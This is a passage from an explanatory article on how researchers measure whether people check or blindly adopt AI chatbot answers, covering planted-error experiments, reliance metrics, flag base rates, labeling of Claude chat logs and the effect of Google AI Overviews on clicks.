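| 2, no incentive | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, incentive | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no incentive | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, incentive | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no incentive | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, incentive | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without an incentive, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people who had no model and 76 for people who could use one. With an incentive, the averages were 38 and 74.

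The incentive made people somewhat more careful. They asked the model less often (in experiment 3, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3), and those with access to it got more answers right. In experiments 3 and 4, people with access to the model also withheld judgment more often when money was at stake, but still far less often than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the incentive's effect on withheld judgment, but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

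If every answer that was neither right nor withheld counts as wrong, the average person with AI access and an incentive lost between 36 and 39 cents over the six questions, while the average person without access lost between 3 and 7 cents. Someone who answered "I don't know" to all six would have lost nothing.

People with AI access seem to have adopted most of what they saw. One of the 18 stored answers, that a cartoon turtle was green, was right under the researchers' marking rules. Another said that the football team wore white with dark blue trim, and a participant who shortened this to "white" would also have been marked right. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 6%, or about 11% if they shortened that one. The groups with AI access and no incentive scored between 7% and 11%.

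### What a missing "I don't know" means

The fall in withheld judgment may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was usually wrong. The participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, so they may have had good reason to follow its advice. People also stop saying "I don't know" when they consult an encyclopaedia, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they had stopped thinking.

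The fall in right answers is better evidence of a problem. Across the groups without an incentive in experiments 2 to 4, people were right on 27.5% of questions without the model and 9.2% with it. The model's answers must therefore have replaced some right answers that people knew or would have guessed, as well as filling gaps.

But part of that fall comes from the marking. One question asked what vehicle a character drives, and the researchers accepted "a car". Someone who had never seen the film could guess "a car" and be marked right, while someone who copied the model's "Fiat 500" would be marked wrong, although a Fiat 500 is also a car. Replacing a vague right answer with a precise wrong one is a real risk of using such models, but the person may have known nothing about the vehicle in the first place.

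The accuracy figures also don't measure how often people are right when they use AI in ordinary life. If people adopt nearly every answer, their accuracy will be close to the model's. People working alone answered about 27% of these questions correctly, so a model that answered 80% correctly would probably have made them far more accurate without any change in how much they thought. Newer models that the researchers tried in July 2026 were often right on the same questions, though they all got the vehicle question wrong.

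Press coverage can make it easy to miss that the researchers chose questions the model would get wrong. The headline of Constantin (2026), *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, omits this. The article also combines figures from different experiments. The fall from 44% to 3% comes from an experiment that didn't measure confidence. In the one that did, withheld judgment fell from 17% to 1% among people without an incentive.

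The starting rates of withheld judgment were 44% and 17% for the same six questions. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking people to rate their confidence had encouraged them to guess. When they dropped the rating in experiment 3, the rate without AI rose to 32%. Researchers can therefore compare rates only when people see the questions in the same format.

Withholding judgment also doesn't show whether someone checked. The researchers did not record whether people who overrode the model had searched the web or asked another model. Someone may write "I don't know" after ten minutes of searching, or because it is the quickest way to finish. When a model is available, copying its answer may be quicker, so some of the fall in "I don't know" answers could come from people who were making little effort with or without the model.

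A more informative experiment would mix right and wrong advice and compare how often people decline to answer in each case. People who are thinking about the answers should decline more often when the advice is wrong, at least on subjects they know something about. If they decline equally often in both cases, they may be cautious, but they aren't telling good answers from bad ones. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the rate of declining to answer falls as far when the advice is usually right.

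## Testing the signals against planted errors

Short times, missing clicks and unedited text are useful signals only if people who show them let more errors through. Researchers can test this with answers they know are right or wrong. They usually plant the wrong ones themselves, as the spacecraft researchers did with their wrong diagnosis.

With a chatbot, the test has four steps:

1. The person answers a question alone, if the design allows it.
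2. The chatbot gives an answer that the researchers have made right or wrong at random.
3. The person gives a final answer, while software records the signal, such as acting within ten seconds.
4. The researchers compare how often the signal appears when people adopt a wrong answer with how often it appears in all other cases.

Those other cases have to include right answers. Suppose the signal is pasting the chatbot's text unchanged. On wrong answers, it will separate adopters from rejecters almost perfectly, because people don't paste answers they reject. But people also paste right answers, whether or not they have checked them, so the signal only detects acceptance, which the researchers could already see from the final answer. Time to action has a milder form of this problem, because typing a different answer takes longer than keeping the chatbot's.

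Comparing people who accepted wrong answers with people who accepted right ones is more informative. Suppose half the participants check everything and catch every error, and the other half never check. Everyone accepts the right answers, so half of those acceptances are unchecked. Only the people who never check accept the wrong answers, so all of those are unchecked. A signal of missing checks should then appear about twice as often when people accept wrong answers, while a signal of acceptance alone would appear equally often either way.

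### Ten decisions scored four ways

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used the full design. In this study, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions alone, saw an AI system's advice, and answered again. The advice was wrong on two of every six questions. The researchers scored the decisions with several measures, including two from Schemmer and colleagues.

The measures are easiest to understand with an example. Here one person answers ten questions, and the advice is wrong on the last four.

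| Question | Correct answer | First answer | Advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | B | D | B | B |
| 4 | D | A | D | D |
| 5 | A | B | A | A |
| 6 | B | C | B | C |
| 7 | C | C | A | C |
| 8 | D | D | B | B |
| 9 | A | A | D | D |
| 10 | B | D | D | D |

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice, divided by all decisions | 8/10 = 80% |
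| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice, divided by decisions where the first answer differed from the advice | 5/7 = 71% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice, divided by decisions where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right | 3/4 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept, divided by decisions where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong | 1/3 = 33% |

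The agreement fraction includes questions 1, 2 and 10, on which the person had already chosen what the model went on to recommend. The switch fraction leaves those out, but it treats the helpful switch on question 3 and the harmful one on question 8 alike. The two relative measures separate them, and show that this person takes good advice but seldom resists bad advice. (If the first answer to question 10 had been C, the move to D would have counted as a switch, but neither relative measure would have included it, because both answers were wrong.)

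Researchers need to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance because a change to the interface can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations slightly raised the overall share of appropriate decisions, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Anyone who looked only at the overall share might have thought that explanations helped people spot errors.

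Each relative measure uses only some of the decisions, so an individual's score can be very unreliable. In the table, relative self-reliance depends on three decisions. If two of six pieces of advice are wrong, as in *Knowing About Knowing*, someone who answers half of the questions correctly without advice would have one usable decision on average, and about one such person in four would have none. Researchers can pool decisions across people, but they need many more questions per person to test whether a signal identifies careless individuals.

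When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone estimates that a bridge is 200 metres long, sees the model's answer of 300, and settles on 275. They moved 75 of the 100 metres towards the model's answer, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. It is negative if they move away from the advice, and undefined if their first estimate already matched it.

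These formulas are worth checking when copied from a secondary source, because some are misprinted. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review inverts the fraction for weight of advice, which would give 1.33 for the bridge and require dividing by zero for anyone who ignored the advice. It also uses absolute values, so even with the fraction corrected, someone who moved from 200 metres to 175 would get the same score as someone who moved to 225. Its formula for relative self-reliance has the same sum in the numerator and denominator, so it always gives 100%. The table's definition of relative self-reliance matches the one in *Knowing About Knowing* and Schemmer and colleagues' definition as reproduced in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), although the latter paper mislabels the formula as relative AI reliance.

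Even correctly printed formulas can define overreliance differently. Raees and Papangelis's appendix defines it as the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by the number of initial disagreements with the advice. The person in the table scores 2/7, or 29%. In what they call the traditional view, any wrong final answer after wrong advice is overreliance, which gives 3/4, or 75%. If researchers count only decisions where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the result is 2/3, or 67%. The 29% would also fall if the model gave more good advice that the person initially disagreed with, even if the person handled bad advice as before.

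### When people might have made the same mistake alone

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments using seven questions from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, and did not ask for first answers. Each question has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

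In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory. A third had no chatbot, and the rest could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on the question page whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short justification.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people used the chatbot | 54.4% | 52.8% |
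| Advice followed, when they used it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Right answers, whether or not they used it | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly.

The planted errors were the mistakes that people tend to make anyway, so the 79.8% isn't the share of answers that faulty advice changed. Someone who had already decided on 10 cents, asked the chatbot and saw "10 cents" would count as having followed it.

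Across all the questions with faulty advice, accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the group without a chatbot. If the advice affected accuracy only when people used the chatbot, which they did on 52.8% of those questions, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points in those cases (14.3 ÷ 0.528). People followed the faulty advice about 80 of every 100 times they consulted the chatbot. By this estimate, they would otherwise have been right in about 27 of those 80 cases, and would probably have been wrong anyway in most of the other 53.

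Losing 27 right answers in every 100 is still a large effect, but the same calculation for accurate advice gives a gain of about 46 points. Averaged over both kinds of question, people with the chatbot were right about 51% of the time, slightly more often than people without it, although half of the advice was wrong. Consulting it was therefore reasonable, even if people checked the answers too little.

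Shaw and Nave also use final answers to infer how people were thinking. When someone consulted a faulty chatbot, they classify following its answer as surrender. They classify overriding it with the right answer as cognitive offloading, which means using a tool while still thinking. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these cases were surrender, 19.7% were offloading, and in the other 7.1% people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong. This classification can't separate someone who copied the answer from someone who worked through the problem, made the usual mistake and got the same answer as the chatbot. A researcher who used it to validate a signal such as short reading time would count both as people who hadn't checked.

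Some of the 485 participants in the second experiment had only 30 seconds for each question. The time limit did not clearly make them more likely to follow faulty advice, which they did 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for participants with no limit. In the pooled analysis, however, people under time pressure were less likely to replace a faulty answer with the right one.

Recording people's answers before they saw the advice would have shown who changed their minds, but it would also have altered the experiment. Buçinca and colleagues, cited by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, found that people overrelied on advice less when they had to decide before seeing it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first, and only four (including some that used both procedures) showed the advice from the start. Most published rates of appropriate reliance may therefore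 come from people who were more careful than they would be with a chatbot at home.

People who commit to an answer first may also become too reluctant to change it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When an AI system contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of the cases where it was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people adopted 79.8% of the wrong advice.

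Much of that difference comes from whom the figures count. Berger's cover only disagreements, while Shaw and Nave's include people who already agreed with the chatbot, and everyone in their figures had chosen to consult it. The tasks and systems also differed. Yet in both cases people followed right advice only slightly more often than wrong advice, by 14 percentage points in Berger's data and 13 in Shaw and Nave's. How often people follow advice seems to vary a great deal between experiments, so a high rate is weak evidence about how well they judge it.

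Having a separate group answer without the chatbot, as Shaw and Nave did, avoids disturbing the people who use it. But this shows only how many answers the advice changed on average, and testing a signal requires knowing which answers changed. As with timing, a compromise is to ask chatbot users for their own answers first on only a random sample of questions.

### What people report about their reliance

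Asking people how much they rely on a model takes much less work than planting errors. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for self-reported reliance has about a 64% chance of being in the top half for following recommendations, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A questionnaire like this could help compare large groups, but it would often misclassify individuals.

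The correlation with using the system's explanations was weaker, at 0.26. People who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, as one would expect if they were checking it. These results don't show that self-reports identify people who adopt errors, because following a recommendation is often right.

Shaw and Nave's data come closer. In their first experiment, participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following faulty advice after consulting the chatbot. But participants rated their trust only after the task, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, so noticing errors may have lowered their ratings.

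People may report their specific actions no more accurately than their general reliance. Kim and colleagues' participants reported reading linked sources for about twice as many answers as the number for which they clicked a source. Raees and Papangelis found that most of the studies they reviewed combined questionnaires with behavioural measures, but they warn that this does not necessarily predict reliance better.

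### Errors that people have a chance of catching

If a planted error is too obvious, anyone who reads the answer will catch it, and reading time will look like an excellent signal. If it is too well hidden, careful and careless people will both miss it, and no signal will seem to work. Neither result shows how well a signal would perform on the errors a real chatbot makes.

Researchers can measure how detectable an error is by telling a separate group that the answer contains one and asking them to find it. Suppose 90% of that group find it, but only 30% of ordinary participants do. Then most people who missed the error could have caught it if they had looked. If only 35% of the group find it, most people who missed it did so because it was hard to find, and a signal shouldn't be judged a failure for not predicting those misses. Researchers can also use mistakes that the model made without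 being told to, as long as experts can identify them reliably. These may be less convenient than planted errors but are more likely to resemble what users will see.

Catching an error takes ability as well as care. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the odds of following faulty advice were about a quarter as high for people who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test. If such people also solve puzzles quickly, researchers could mistake speed for a sign of care. They can reduce this problem by comparing how each person behaved on the errors that person caught and missed.

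Precautions against careless participants can remove the signal altogether. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju disabled the submit button for the first 30 seconds of each question to stop people rushing. That is reasonable in a study of how people weigh advice, but in a study of time to action it would hide the fastest acceptances, which are of most interest.

Participants in these experiments usually have little to lose. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies recruited crowd workers or other lay people, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. In *Knowing About Knowing*, a wrong decision cost the participant a £0.05 bonus.

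Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows how much payment and feedback can change behaviour. They gave some of their 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer, and told them after each question whether they were right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Faulty advice overridden | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers on one question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

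People who received payment and feedback rejected faulty advice twice as often, without rejecting more good advice. They also did much better on the question they answered without a chatbot. Some of the extra rejections probably came from working harder on the puzzles, which gave people a right answer to compare with the chatbot's. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people received both.

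People also learn from feedback that the chatbot makes mistakes. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju cite research showing that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. After the first error, participants may check more than they normally would or stop using the advice, but only if they notice the error. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which gave no feedback, people who received more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

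Feedback can also change how people see themselves. In *Knowing About Knowing*, a tutorial that corrected people's mistakes made reliance on the AI less appropriate among those who had underestimated themselves. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suggest that these people may have come to think they were better than the AI.

The first wrong answer a person sees is therefore the cleanest test of ordinary behaviour, preferably after a run of right ones, as in the spacecraft experiments. Researchers should at least report results for it separately from those for later wrong answers. Randomly varying its position would help to separate growing suspicion from fatigue.

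Shaw and Nave debriefed their participants, and anyone who plants errors needs to do the same. A person who leaves an experiment believing a false claim about a drug could act on it later. Researchers should tell participants which answers were wrong and give them the right ones. Before the debriefing, they can ask whether participants suspected the errors were deliberate, because afterwards many may feel they knew all along. They should also ask participants not to discuss the errors with people who have yet to take part, especially when everyone comes from the same university.

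These experiments need many more participants when error rates are realistic. Suppose researchers want 300 decisions on wrong advice and each participant answers ten questions. They need 60 people if half of the advice is wrong, 300 if 10% is wrong, and 1,500 if 2% is wrong. This is a practical reason to plant far more errors than users would normally meet, but doing so makes the results harder to apply outside the experiment.

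### Why a good flag can be wrong most of the time

Suppose researchers combine several signals into a flag that marks 75% of the cases in which people adopt a wrong answer and 38.3% of all other cases. Suppose also that people adopt 60% of the wrong answers they see. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers when only the error rate changes.

| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers adopted | Adopted errors flagged | Other cases flagged | Flags that point to an adopted error |
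|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 225 | 268 | 46% |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 360 | 11% |
| 2% | 12 | 9 | 378 | 2% |

In an experiment where half of the answers are wrong, nearly half of the flags are true. If the researchers then use the flag on a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, about eight in nine flags are false, even though the flag works the same way. Cases where nobody adopted an error now far outnumber cases where someone did, so even a moderate false alarm rate produces many more false flags than true ones.

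More generally, if p is the share of all cases in which someone adopts a wrong answer, the share of flags that are true is

0.75p / (0.75p + 0.383(1 − p))

Here p is 0.6 times the error rate, so it falls as the chatbot makes fewer errors. At a 10% error rate, half of the flags would be true only if the flag fired in about 4.8% of the other cases, instead of 38.3%.

The number of flags is also a poor measure of progress. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the number of errors people adopt per 1,000 answers falls from 60 to 12, but the number of flags falls only from 405 to 387.

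A false flag in this table doesn't necessarily mean that the person checked. Many of the 360 may have adopted a right answer without checking it, which is the behaviour the flag is meant to detect. The experiment doesn't show how many did, because it counts a flag as correct only if the person adopted an error. The 11% is therefore the chance that a flagged person adopted a wrong answer, and the chance that they didn't check could be much higher.

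The other figures may also change outside the laboratory. People at home ask about subjects they know and often need only one line of an answer, so they may act quickly on more of the right answers. If the flag fired in 50% of the other cases, only 9% of flags would be true at a 10% error rate. People might also adopt more or fewer of the wrong answers than in the experiment.

The flag could still help decide which answers to examine. At a 10% error rate, 11% of flagged answers involve an adopted error, compared with 2.5% of unflagged ones. Experts would find 45 of the 60 adopted errors by grading the 405 flagged answers, but only about 24 by grading 405 randomly chosen ones. Grading a random sample of unflagged answers as well would show how many errors the flag misses in ordinary use.

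## Measuring checks in chat logs

A company that runs a chatbot already stores its users' conversations, so it can look for checks in ordinary use without recruiting anyone. Because there are too many conversations for people to read, the company has a language model mark whether each one in a random sample contains a behaviour such as questioning the chatbot's reasoning. The company should test the model's labels against human ones before comparing groups of conversations.

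Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, did most of this measurement for its *AI Fluency Index*, released in February. It used its model Claude Sonnet 4 to search each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours. These come from a list of 24 that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with Anthropic to describe skilled use of AI. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen outside the chat.

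Three of the 11 behaviours resemble checking. The table shows the share of conversations that contained each one, overall and split by whether Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

| Behaviour | All conversations | With an artifact | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questions reasoning that doesn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
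| Identifies context that the AI may be missing | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

One conversation can count in all three rows, so the share with at least one of these behaviours could be anywhere from 20.3% to 44.8%. The last row is the weakest evidence of checking. Someone who tells Claude about a nut allergy halfway through planning a menu may have spotted a problem in the answer or just remembered the allergy.

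Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out anyone who acted on the first reply without writing back. If half of all conversations ended after one reply and contained no visible check, the overall fact-checking rate would be about 4%.

Longer conversations also give people more chances to show a behaviour. If someone has a 2% chance of questioning Claude in each message, they will do so at least once in 10% of five-message conversations and 33% of twenty-message ones. This may partly explain why Anthropic found questioning in 17.9% of conversations where people refined Claude's work and only 3.2% of the others. The definitions of questioning and refining also overlap, since someone who questions an answer is already doing more than accepting it and moving on.

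### How accurate the labels are

Anthropic tested whether its results were stable and found that the rates of most behaviours varied by one to five percentage points from day to day, and by three points or fewer across six languages. But a model that mislabels chats in the same way every day would also give stable results. Anthropic reports manually reviewing 200 chats that its filter had excluded, but doesn't mention comparing the 11 behaviour labels with human judgments.

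Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did make such a comparison. They used language models to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, each with the levels none, mild, moderate and severe. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is only limited evidence of agreement, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

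Here too, false alarms inflate the reported rate of rare behaviours. Suppose people check facts in 4% of conversations, and the model detects 80% of those but wrongly marks 5% of the rest. The reported rate would be 8%, twice the true rate.

When a model labels the chats, its errors will usually make the difference between two groups look smaller than it is, provided it errs equally often in both. If it errs more often in one group, it can create a difference where none exists. For example, a user who complains that a button doesn't work has tested the program Claude wrote, but a model set up to find fact-checking might miss the complaint, and that alone could make people who receive programs look less careful.

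### Fewer visible checks when Claude made something

The fact-checking rate was 3.7 percentage points lower, or about 40% lower in relative terms, when Claude produced an artifact. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the smaller group had 1,209 conversations. People also gave Claude more direction in conversations with artifacts. They stated their goal more often (64% compared with 49.3%) and were more likely to refine the result.

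Anthropic offers three possible explanations for the drop in checking. Artifacts may look so finished that people see no need to question them. The tasks may depend less on facts, as when someone designs a web page instead of writing a legal analysis. Or people may evaluate artifacts outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

The second explanation could account for the whole gap in fact-checking. Suppose people check facts in 12% of conversations about factual subjects and 3% of conversations about design, whether or not Claude makes an artifact. If 69% of the conversations without artifacts are factual, compared with 28% of those with artifacts, the overall rates would be 9.2% and 5.5%, the same as Anthropic found. Comparing conversations about the same kind of task would show how much of the gap remains.

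Comparisons over time have a similar problem, which matters because Anthropic intends the index as a baseline for tracking change. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of possible distortion became more common during 2025 in conversations that users had rated. The increase also appeared within the six subjects where such signs were most common, so a change in what people discussed could not fully explain it. But different people may have been giving ratings by the end of the year, or the same people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

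Some press coverage misreported Anthropic's figures. ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026) reported a 3.1-point difference in the rate of questioning as the rate itself, which was 13% in conversations with artifacts. It made the same mistake with how often users identified missing context, giving 5.2% instead of 15.8%.

The headline also gave a rate per conversation as if it were a rate per user. The two rates can differ widely, as they did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, and Anthropic published no rate per user.

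The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less ...* gives the percentage points correctly, but its headline presents polish as the cause. Anthropic compared conversations with and without artifacts, and did not measure how polished the output looked. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* describes the artifact data as "correlative, not causal". But the guide also refers to an "artifact effect", which encourages readers to make the same causal mistake.

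### When checks move out of the chat

A log can show checking going down while it is really going up. In this example, each off-platform check is separate from the visible ones:

| Checks per 100 conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the chat | 10 | 6 |
| Off-platform | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 30 | 32 |

The company sees a 40% fall in checks in its chat logs, although people are checking slightly more overall than before. This could happen if the chatbot started citing its sources, so that people looked them up instead of asking where a claim came from. Conversely, a new "verify" button might move checks into the chat, and the company could then report an improvement when total checking had stayed the same or fallen.

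Estimating the hidden checks once and then scaling up the visible ones can still give the wrong total. In the "before" column, the total is three times the visible count. Multiplying the later visible count by three gives 18 checks, but there were 32.

In Anthropic's data, about four more off-platform checks per 100 conversations with artifacts would close the fact-checking gap between conversations with and without artifacts. People could easily make that many extra checks on programs, since most people who ask for a program presumably run it, and programmers often postpone their checks until after they have accepted the code. It is less clear that people make that many extra checks on documents, which they can send to someone else without testing anything. Running a program tests whether it works, but may not reveal an error such as a wrong tax rate.

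### What a follow-up message means

Even when a possible check is visible, the words often don't settle what the person was doing.

| Follow-up message | Why it may reflect a check | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | The person doubts the answer. | The person wants reassurance and will accept any yes. |
| "Make it shorter." | The person read the text and found padding. | The person saw only that it was long. |
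| "What about Sundays?" | The person noticed that the answer left them out. | The person has moved on to a new question. |
| "It opened in 2019." | The person compared the date with a source or with memory. | The person is adding a detail they forgot to mention. |

Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which people compulsively sought reassurance, asking questions such as "are you sure?" over 10 to more than 200 exchanges despite receiving consistent answers. Counting challenges would make these users appear to be the most careful in the log. When the researchers had a model rate conversations for distorted beliefs, they told it not to treat "are you sure?" as effective pushback if the user then accepted increasingly confident speculation. The label for a check therefore has to depend on both the challenge and what follows it. A message that gives a reason or names a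 source is better evidence of a check than one that only expresses doubt.

The share of answers people challenge also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, which the log seldom shows. Suppose people challenge 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the share they challenge falls from 7.8% to 4.9%, even though they are just as alert.

The log also usually doesn't show whether anyone used the answer. A conversation may end because the person got what they needed or because they gave up, so Anthropic's percentages include conversations in which nobody used the answer.

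### Users who said they had acted

People sometimes come back and tell the chatbot what they did. Sharma and colleagues looked for such reports in conversations that showed moderate or severe potential for distortion. They instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to count explicit statements about the past, such as "I booked the flight", to ignore plans beginning "I'm going to", and to use the label "unknown" when the evidence was unclear.

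A user counted as having taken a distorted action only if they attributed the action to the chatbot's influence and expressed regret or resentment, or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgment. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and wished they hadn't. The model flagged distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations. It flagged distorted beliefs in 0.048%, but the criteria were different. The belief had to be false, and a user could qualify by saying they were now convinced of it, even if they hadn't acted on it.

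Neither figure therefore measures how often people act on answers. The 0.018% could include someone who regretted relying on the chatbot too much, but not someone who sent Claude's draft and was pleased with the result. To measure adoption, a company could keep the rule about past statements and drop the conditions about regret and false beliefs.

It would still miss most cases where people acted on advice, because people rarely have a reason to report back. Those who do are unlikely to be typical, since they may have run into trouble or want help with the next step. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation in isolation, so they would also have missed someone who reported an action in a new chat without explaining where the advice came from.

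For these reasons they consider their rates likely to be lower bounds, but this also depends on the labels containing few false positives. They had only a handful of confirmed examples for refining the instructions. Their analysis of possible action distortion covers 13,172 conversations, and the 0.018% rate corresponds to about 270 conversations. If the model had wrongly marked 1% of the 13,172, about 130 of the 270 would be mistakes.

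A user's report that they acted on an answer doesn't show whether they checked it first, but the timing of the report can help. If someone writes "I sent it" twenty seconds after a long draft appears, they had little time to test it. If they write it two days later, the log contains almost no evidence of what they did in between.

Approval ratings can't replace information about what happened, because users who still believe something false have no reason to complain. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

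### Adding what the log leaves out

The most direct way to learn what the logs don't show is to send a short survey to a random subsample. A day or so after a conversation, the company could ask the user about one particular answer: whether they used it, whether they checked it first and how, and whether they already knew it was right. Asking about one answer is better than asking about habits, though people may still exaggerate, as Kim and colleagues' participants seem to have done about reading sources. The company should also compare the logs of people who reply with those of people who don't, because careful users may be more willing to answer surveys.

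A few hundred survey replies would show that off-platform checks outnumber visible ones in the example above. Detecting the rise from 30 to 32 would take about 8,000 replies in each period, assuming no conversation has more than one check. The survey has to be repeated whenever the product changes, because the ratio of visible to off-platform checks may also change.

Linking conversations to outcomes would help show which answers people used and which were wrong. An employer that provides a chatbot could record, with its employees' consent, whether a drafted report went to a client and whether anyone later corrected it. But an uncorrected report may still contain an error that nobody has noticed. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and analysing several of a person's conversations together, which could also reveal delayed consequences. Browser tracking can also record visits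 to other websites.

Finally, human reviewers should label a random sample of the conversations that the model marked and another of those it didn't, without seeing the model's labels. In the earlier example, where the model marked 8% of conversations as containing fact-checking, reviewers would find a real check in 40% of the marked conversations and about 0.9% of the unmarked ones. Weighting those figures by the size of each group gives 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 0.9%, or about 4%, which is the true rate. Reviewers should do this separately for conversations with and without artifacts, in case the model's errors differ between the two.

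## Tracking what people do after an AI search answer

Browser tracking can record what people do after they leave a chatbot or a page of search results. In a browser panel, volunteers let researchers record the addresses of the pages they visit, often for weeks. In a field experiment, researchers also change something at random, such as whether an AI answer appears, which gives them a comparison group. In both kinds of study, people do their own searches, which matter to them, unlike the six quiz questions in Yazan and colleagues' extension study.

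Most of these studies look at AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows on many results pages. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the summaries take visitors away from publishers, so they counted clicks without working out which ones people made to check the summary.

### Hiding AI summaries from Google users

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports a randomised experiment with 1,065 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. For two weeks, an extension in their Chrome browser recorded which pages they visited, what Google showed them, and where they clicked and scrolled.

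The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It still recorded which searches would have produced an overview, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups. They counted outbound organic clicks, which are clicks on links to outside websites, excluding advertisements.

| Kind of search | Measure | Google as usual | Overviews hidden |
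|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers an overview | Outbound organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Triggers an overview | Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Does not trigger one | Outbound organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Does not trigger one | Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38%, from 0.61 to 0.38 per search. They also made a search with no click 33% more likely, a rise of 18 percentage points. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, where the extension changed nothing, the small differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

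About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, the average person made about 16 outbound clicks in two weeks with overviews and 24 without. People searched about as often either way, so they didn't make up for the missing clicks with extra searches. Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. When the overview was lower down, people clicked equally often with and without it, although Google may place overviews lower for different kinds of question.

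At the end, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. More than 95% of people in each group had noticed no change to the page or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic without measurably improving users' experience, though satisfaction ratings don't show which group ended up better informed.

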